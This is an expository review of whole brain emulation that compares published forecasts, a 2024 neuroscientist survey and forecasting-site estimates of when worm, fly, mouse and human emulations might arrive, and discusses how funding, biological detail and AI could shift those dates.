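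Knowing what a circuit does can replace some of those recordings. Ashwin Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) modelled a circuit of about 3,000 neurons in the larval zebrafish brainstem that helps the fish hold its gaze steady. Loops in the circuit keep its activity going after a brief signal. They used simple units that add up their inputs, with connection strengths based on synapse counts and signs (excitatory or inhibitory) taken from earlier experiments. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position, as measured in 20 other fish. The researchers already knew that the circuit had to hold a signal and what its main parts were.

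The theory is encouraging for emulation because it suggests that researchers don't need to record every cell. But a student network could learn to match its teacher only because its equations could describe the teacher. If a real brain uses neuropeptides and the model can't represent them, the model may not match the brain whatever gains are chosen. The recordings also have to come from the network being modelled, so someone with only a preserved brain would still have to infer each cell's properties from the scan.

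### What a fly emulation would show about human cells

Suppose an emulated fly could find food, court a mate, sleep, and learn to avoid a smell, and also passed tests that other researchers chose after the model was finished. This would show that a manageable set of cell models can be enough for a whole brain, including at least some plasticity and neuromodulation. Researchers could then remove features from the model, as Koch and Buice proposed, to find out which ones the fly needed.

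It would also show that a large number of cell types need not be a barrier. Biologists have sorted the fly brain's neurons into more than 8,000 types, not far below the 10,000 that Sandberg and Bostrom gave as a maximum for humans. If one simple model with a few adjustments worked for nearly all the fly's types, it would be more reasonable to expect that human types also differ in only a few important ways.

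Modelling rules that work for flies might not work for humans. Glutamate often inhibits neurons in the fly's brain, but it is the main excitatory transmitter in the human brain. A modeller who copied the fly's rule would treat most neurons in the human cortex as inhibitory when they are excitatory. Human cortical neurons also have long dendrites with NMDA receptors, which made a simulated rat neuron much harder for an artificial network to imitate. Even if single-compartment models work for fly neurons, human neurons might still need models with several compartments.

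The worm results may not apply to larger brains either. Randi and colleagues suggest that fast signalling by diffusing neuropeptides may suit an animal as small as a worm, and that distance could make it slower or weaker in larger brains. A human emulation might therefore depend less on these signals than a worm emulation, although human neurons also release neuropeptides.

Flies and people also differ in how much they depend on learning. Many of a fly's reflexes come from wiring that is similar in every fly, so an emulation could feed and groom correctly even if its rules for learning were poor. A person's knowledge and character depend far more on what their own brain has learned, and an emulation would have to keep those memories stable for years instead of weeks. Sandberg and Bostrom's test, in which researchers train an animal before scanning it, would show whether the fly's cell models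 were good enough for learning and memory if the emulation also had to learn something new.

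## What researchers predict and why their dates differ

Nobody has emulated even a worm or a fly, so forecasters can't date a human emulation by extrapolating from earlier successes. Published forecasts range from 2028 to thousands of years from now, and some scientists say human emulation will never happen. The dates differ partly because people quote them without saying what event was predicted or under what conditions.

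### Forecasts by individuals

Henry Markram made the best-known forecast whose date has passed. At a TED conference in Oxford in July 2009, he said a detailed simulation of a human brain was possible within ten years. The European Union later promised about a billion euros to the Human Brain Project, which he had proposed, but the project ended in 2023 without such a simulation. The Fudan team's 2024 model wasn't the detailed simulation he described either, because its neurons were far simpler than the ones he had in mind.

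In an interview around 2010, Hanson said emulation was about thirty years away if cell modelling advanced enough. In a later post on Overcoming Bias, he estimated "within roughly a century", but only because people had asked for a date. He added that the date isn't central to his argument, which requires only that emulation arrive before other kinds of human-level AI. The two estimates are compatible if the extra seventy years or so allow for slow progress on cell models, though he doesn't explain the difference that way.

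Kenneth Miller wrote in a 2015 article that it will be "a very long time" before anyone can preserve a brain in enough detail. In the same sentence, which BioEdge's *Mind the gap* quotes in full, he imagines a civilization much further in the future, "perhaps thousands or even millions of years from now", that might be able to recreate the mind from it. He doesn't say that emulation must take that long, but the Brain Preservation Foundation treated the figure as his estimate of how long the project could take. His only other number is a "wild guess" of centuries for a brain-sized connectome.

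Most of Miller's critics also expected a long wait. Gary Marcus, in the reply that Freethought Blogs quotes, saw "a very good chance" of uploads within "a century or two at most". The blog post *The feasibility of mind uploading* (SelfAwarePatterns, 2015) said that most neuroscientists its author had read were less conservative than Miller and also thought a century or two might be enough. The philosopher David Chalmers told Scientific American that uploading would raise practical questions "sometime in the next century or so". The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted uploads much sooner, by 2045.

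Daniel Levitin, a neuroscientist who reviewed *The Age of Em*, wrote in a comment on Overcoming Bias that emulation would happen eventually. He was "only quibbling about the time scale", but he didn't suggest a different one. By contrast, First Things' *Your Mind Uploaded in a Computer Would Not Be You* quotes the neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis, who told the BBC that reducing a human brain to a digital medium is "simply impossible". His reason was that nobody can write code for intuition, beauty or love, an objection that better cell models wouldn't answer.

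Kenneth Hayworth, the president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, has compared emulating a human brain to a moon shot that would take large resources over decades. He is estimating how long the work would take once someone agrees to fund it. The comparison somewhat understates the difficulty, because engineers in the 1960s already knew the physics of rocket flight, whereas nobody yet knows all the rules that brain cells follow.

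The earliest date for emulating a human brain comes from a May 2023 meeting near Oxford. According to Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome discussed the potential for uploading a human brain within five years. He thought a project could scan every synapse within a year for under $100 million, and that the kind of AI behind language models could learn to interpret the scan. He wanted to test the method on simpler brains first. Hanson told the same meeting that the age of emulations could begin in the next century.

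Schons gives the most detailed recent forecast. He expects an accurate emulation of an animal with under a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or larval fish, in three to eight years from 2026. If that succeeds, he thinks a mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He would not be surprised if the mouse emulation took ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer, or if the costs were ten times higher.

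In a May 2026 article, the Allen Institute wrote that human emulation "might happen in our lifetime" and was "likely a few decades away". The article is not independent support for Schons, because it presents the findings of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, which Schons led and an Allen Institute researcher co-wrote, and repeats the estimate of three to eight years for a fish or fly. "Our lifetime" is also vague and could mean 2050 to one reader and 2100 to another.

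### The survey of neuroscientists

Hanson once complained on Overcoming Bias that few neuroscientists publicly expected emulation soon and that "no one has even bothered to survey them". Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie later surveyed them between August and October 2024 for *What are memories made of?* (2025). They wrote to one group that had published on engrams, the physical traces of memories in the brain, and another that had submitted work to COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience.

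| Group | Working email addresses | Responses | Finished the survey | Payment offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engram experts | 273 | 33 (12.1%) | 25 | $75 |
| COSYNE neuroscientists | 3,830 | 279 (7.3%) | 205 | $20 |

Most of the 28 questions were about how brains store memories. The survey defined an emulation as a digital brain that copies the original's internal causal structure so closely that its behaviour would be "indistinguishable from the biological version on which it was based". Respondents gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated at least one worm, one mouse and one human. The table shows the median answers.

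| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The first survey of neuroscientists produced an estimate of about a century for human emulation, similar to Hanson's. It also gives some support to Levitin's view that emulation is a matter of "when, not if", since only 10.3% of respondents saw less than a 10% chance that anyone would ever emulate a human. But the other respondents may still disagree with him, because someone who sees a 20% chance thinks it probably won't happen.

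The width of each range shows how unsure the typical respondent was, not how much respondents disagreed with one another. For a human, the median answers for 10% and 90% confidence are 125 years apart, so quoting only "2125" leaves out how unsure these neuroscientists were.

The answer options also affected the results. Respondents had to round to one of twelve answers: every tenth year from 2025 to 2095, then 2125, 2150, 2200 or "Never". An answer of 2125 could therefore mean any year from about 2110 to 2137. Someone who expected emulation in 3000 had to choose between 2200 and "Never", so respondents couldn't give a forecast like the one people attribute to Miller.

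About 92% of the people invited didn't respond, and their views may differ from those of the people who did. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which should have kept the survey from attracting mainly people excited about uploading. Some respondents took the task lightly or found it hard, and in the comments respondents called some of their answers "wild speculation" and questioned what counts as an emulation. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues include a researcher at the European Biostasis Foundation, which works on preserving people after death, so it would be useful for a team with no stake in preservation to repeat the survey.

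### Forecasting sites

Public forecasting sites combine the estimates of whoever chooses to take part. The closest match to the survey is Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019). In October 2025, the combined estimate of its 173 forecasters was November 2073, with a range of January 2042 to 2207. The 2073 estimate is about half a century earlier than the neuroscientists' median and within ten years of the 2064 estimate from Sandberg's 2014 model.

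In August 2025, 19 traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, put the chance of human whole brain emulation before 2100 at 80%. To count, more than 75% of philosophers of mind must be satisfied that at least one person has been emulated and that the person's identity survived. In October 2025, Manifold traders gave a 34% chance that a human brain would be fully digitized by 2035. This would require only a scan that captures over 90% of the synapses, along with cell types and approximate synaptic strengths. Even so, 34% looks high, given that the US government's programme aims only to have the infrastructure for a complete mouse connectome by 2033. Neither figure is strong evidence, because so few people were betting and they used play money.

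The table puts the main forecasts side by side.

| Forecaster | Event | Date | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markram, 2009 | Detailed simulation of a human brain | By 2019 | Enough funding |
| Hanson, about 2010 | Human emulation | About 2040 | Cell modelling advances enough |
| Miller, 2015 | Brain-sized connectome | Centuries | A "wild guess" |
| Miller, 2015 | Reviving a mind from a preserved brain | Perhaps thousands or millions of years | Better preservation comes first |
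| Marcus, 2015 | Brain uploads | By about 2115 to 2215 | Technology keeps advancing |
| Kurzweil, reported in 2015 | Brain uploads | By 2045 | None reported |
| Hayworth, reported in about 2015 | Human emulation | Decades of work | Society commits large resources |
| Hanson, later post | Human emulation | Within about a century | None |
| McIntyre, 2023 | Uploading a human brain | Possibly by 2028 | Tests on simpler brains succeed |
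| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024 survey | Emulation indistinguishable from the original human | 2125 | None |
| Metaculus, 2025 | Human brain "emulated in full" | 2073 | None |
| Schons, 2026 | Generic human emulation | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later | Success with small animals, and tens of billions of dollars |

### Different events

Some of these forecasters disagree less than their dates suggest. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, with data from many individuals and nobody's personal memories. Miller was writing about the much harder goal of having a dead person's mind wake up with its own memories, feelings and patterns of thought (see the long extract in *Is it possible to upload our minds into a computer*, Whateverist, 2015). Both could be right if a generic emulation arrives around 2050 and a personal one takes centuries more.

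The biologist who wrote the Freethought Blogs post makes the same distinction. He accepts that people might someday build something as complicated as a brain, but calls an exact copy of a particular brain unrealistic because he thinks it would need the position and state of every molecule. In the comments, he allows that a brain might tolerate some errors, but doubts that anyone could achieve even that lower accuracy.

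Survey respondents gave a median probability of 40% that someone could ever, in theory, reproduce an animal's remembered behaviour from its preserved brain, using recordings only from other members of the species. The median rose to 62% when they could also assume recordings from the same animal's brain cells. This suggests that a good deal of neuroscientists' doubt, but not all of it, is about inferring an individual's cell properties from a scan.

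The dates must depend on who is forecasting as well as on the event being forecast. Metaculus asks all its forecasters the same question, and their range still covers 165 years. The Manifold traders give an 80% chance before 2100 to emulations that satisfy philosophers about personal identity, which should come last if difficulty alone determined the dates. The neuroscientists give less than 50% by then for an emulation that only has to behave like the original.

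### How much detail the brain needs

People who think a brain depends on finer detail should expect a longer wait for emulation. If supercomputers keep improving at their past rate, computers able to run protein-level models would arrive about 17 years later than those able to run models with ion channels, and computers able to track every molecule would arrive about 88 years later. Disagreement over detail could account for the gap between Schons's prediction of the late 2040s and the survey's prediction of 2125. Computing alone can't account for a wait of thousands of years unless its growth slows sharply. Miller's doubts are mainly about preserving and understanding the detail.

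The neuroscientists in the survey agree only broadly about how much detail matters. Of the respondents, 70.5% thought that long-term memories lie mainly in the connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses, rather than in molecular details. But a majority also thought that reading a memory from a brain would require at least some information about the types and locations of individual molecules. When Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked how likely it was that a well-preserved brain would hold enough information to decode any long-term memories, the answers clustered around 10% and 75%, and relatively few were near the median of 41%.

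This survey is the best place to test whether beliefs about the necessary level of detail affect the predicted dates, because the same people gave both. But a correlation would not prove that they do, since someone who is generally hopeful about technology might choose a coarser level of detail and an earlier date without basing one on the other. Researchers could test this better by asking each person for three dates, assuming in turn that single-compartment neurons are enough, that the model needs ion channels, and that it needs protein-level detail. If people's dates agreed closely under the same assumption, the dispute would be mostly about how much biological detail is needed.

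### Who makes the forecasts

People who expect emulation to take centuries have little reason to spend their careers on it, so those who do work on it are probably more optimistic than other neuroscientists, even if working on it doesn't change their views. The 2023 workshop's stated aims included finding ways to speed up emulation, and its thirty or so participants included the heads of organizations that promote or sell brain preservation. Even so, the participants didn't all agree. Renaud Jolivet said other speakers had overlooked glia, and Barry Bentley argued that signals outside synapses matter more than people had thought.

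Specialists may also be more optimistic because they know more. Schons says he found emulation absurd in 2023 and changed his mind after a year of research, mainly because of new brain-mapping methods. That is some evidence that people predict earlier dates as they learn more. But he is one person, and he based his estimate for small animals partly on dozens of conversations with experts, many of whom presumably work in the field because they are hopeful about it.

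The survey found little sign that expertise makes neuroscientists more optimistic. The engram experts' median estimate for decoding memories from a preserved brain was 30%, compared with 50% for the COSYNE group. There were only about 25 to 33 engram experts, so this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10). People who said they knew more about neural modelling gave slightly higher estimates, but that could also be due to chance. Older respondents were somewhat more doubtful. These comparisons are about whether decoding is possible and don't directly measure when respondents expect it.

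An experiment could test whether specialists are more optimistic than other neuroscientists because they know more about the field or because optimists are more likely to become specialists. Researchers could choose neuroscientists at random, give half of them a summary of recent progress and its problems, and then ask everyone for dates. If the summary moved dates most of the way towards Schons's, that would suggest other neuroscientists are pessimistic because they don't know the field well. If it hardly moved them, it would be more likely that specialists chose the field because they were already optimistic.

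### Funding

Schons and Hayworth estimate how long emulation would take with full funding. The neuroscientists in the survey and the forecasters on Metaculus predict when it will happen, so they have to allow for the chance that nobody pays for it. Suppose someone thinks a human emulation has an even chance of arriving by 2050 with full funding and almost no chance without it. If the chance of full funding is 20%, that person should put the chance of emulation by 2050 at only about 10%, and might well not reach an even chance until 2125. Schons and the neuroscientists could therefore agree about the science and still give different dates.

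Money is a constraint. Schons estimates that emulating a small animal would cost about $100 million, and that aligned recordings and scans of a single larval zebrafish have already cost more than $10 million. Nobody has committed the tens of billions he expects a human emulation to cost. The Human Brain Project had hundreds of millions of euros and still did not produce what Markram had predicted, but this is only weak evidence against the funding explanation, because the project spent much of its money on databases, computing services and other research.

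Existing data can't show how much of the spread in predicted dates comes from different assumptions about funding. Researchers could easily measure this by asking each survey respondent for two dates, one assuming current spending and one assuming a guaranteed $10 billion a year. If the typical second date were also around 2125, that would suggest neuroscientists' doubts are mainly about the science rather than the budget.

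### Whether AI will speed up neuroscience

AI has already reduced the work of proofreading connectomes. If PATHFINDER's roughly 80-fold gain applied to all the proofreading in the Wellcome Trust's 2023 estimate for a mouse connectome, the total cost would fall by a factor of 25 to 38, to between about $290 million and $560 million. Imaging accounts for $200–300 million of that, which better proofreading would not reduce.

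Schons expects this pattern to hold for emulation in general, which involves dozens of interdependent steps. Many of these are physical work on living or preserved tissue, which faster software can't speed up. He also points out that people learn much of this work through years of practice. For cell models, experiments on slow processes will probably limit progress. Measuring how a synapse changes over a month takes a month, and ten such experiments take ten months if each depends on the result of the last. AI could still help a great deal by choosing better experiments, running many at once and fitting models to the results.

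McIntyre's five-year forecast depends on a bigger role for AI. He thinks a model trained on enough scans could learn how a brain's structure determines its activity, so people wouldn't have to work out the rules for each type of cell. That would avoid much of the slow work Schons describes. But the training would need paired scans and recordings, which nobody has for a whole mammalian brain. McIntyre himself told the workshop that it would be a challenge to account for plasticity and other fine-grained dynamic processes.

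Forecasters on the Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* (will_aldred, 2024) seem to side with Schons. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. In December 2024 the 49 forecasters gave a 1.5% chance, with a range from 0.1% to 30%, and in November 2025 the estimate was 1%. These forecasters evidently don't expect AGI to solve the problem almost at once. Their answer would still fit a wait of ten or fifteen years after AGI, which is far shorter than most of the other forecasts imply.

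AI could also delay emulation by removing a reason to pay for it. Jacob Cannell argued at the 2023 workshop that emulation makes economic sense only if it costs no more than equally capable AI. Hanson expected emulations to come first and do most of the world's work. In October 2025, the 434 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016) gave a 1% chance that emulation would be the first route to human-level digital intelligence. If they are right, the money for human emulation will have to come from people who want it for medicine, science or personal survival.

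The neuroscientists answered the survey in 2024 and weren't asked what they assumed about AI, so nobody can tell whether they had already factored a large AI speed-up into the 2125 estimate. Repeating the survey would show whether their dates have changed, but any change could be due to new brain maps and better simulations as well as AI.

### Relevant expertise and track records

Hanson said, in a passage that a reader quoted back to him on Overcoming Bias, that he was happy to accept neuroscientists' expertise, but mainly on how hard it is to scan brain cells and model them. That is a fair division, though expertise also varies within neuroscience. People who map brains know what a scan costs, and people who record from cells know where models fail. Neither group has special knowledge of whether a government will spend $50 billion or how fast AI will improve. Nobody has finished an emulation,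 so no one knows from experience which difficulties appear only at the end.

A good forecasting record could partly make up for that, but few forecasts about emulation have reached their predicted dates. The table includes some forecasts about components of emulation and about AI.

| Forecast | Due | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Markram, 2009: detailed simulation of a human brain | 2019 | Missed |
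| Dalrymple, 2011: worm emulation solved | 2020 | Missed |
| Brain Preservation Foundation, about 2015: reliable, validated preservation of human brains | About 2025 | Partly met |
| Brain Preservation Foundation, about 2015: validated models of long-term memory storage, starting with simple animals | About 2025 | Largely missed |
| Lee, 2011: computers unlikely to predict the shape of an arbitrary protein in our lifetimes | No fixed date | Too pessimistic |
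| Wellcome Trust, 2023: $7–21 billion to proofread a mouse connectome | No fixed date | Probably too pessimistic |

The preservation forecast is hard to evaluate. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues describe a method that preserves the fine structure of an animal's brain very well in the laboratory, but they add that it may not work as well outside it, where brains often deteriorate before anyone can treat them. Their survey also shows that neuroscientists still don't agree on which features of a synapse or cell store memory.

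Of these forecasts, the overly optimistic ones were mostly about biology that needed new experiments, while the overly pessimistic ones were about tasks that software could learn from large collections of existing data. Hanson, for example, estimated on Overcoming Bias that at past rates AI would need two to four centuries to reach human level in a typical subfield, and a reader later commented that the post had "aged badly". This is a reason for caution about cell models, which depend heavily on new experiments. But six or seven well-known cases are not a fair sample, and people are more likely to remember spectacular mistakes.

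The record is also bound to look worse for optimists, because their forecasts can be checked sooner. A forecast of emulation within ten years can fail after ten years, but only an early success can disprove a forecast that it will take centuries. So the fact that sceptics haven't been proved wrong yet doesn't show that they forecast well.

No group has had its predictions about brain emulation scored. Metaculus scores its forecasters on resolved questions, but most of those concern other subjects and much shorter periods. Its question on human brain emulation is scheduled to resolve in January 2300, so few of the people answering it will learn from the result.

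A more useful test should be possible within about eight years. If Schons is right, a good emulation of a fly or larval fish will exist by 2034. The typical neuroscientist in the survey gave only a 10% chance that anyone would have emulated even a worm by 2035. The two forecasts use different animals and standards, but an emulated fly that passed demanding tests would surprise the neuroscientists much more than it would surprise Schons. If there were still no such fly in 2035, even with the $100 million he asks for, the neuroscientists' later dates would look better. Without that money, the lack of a fly would be little evidence for or against either forecast.
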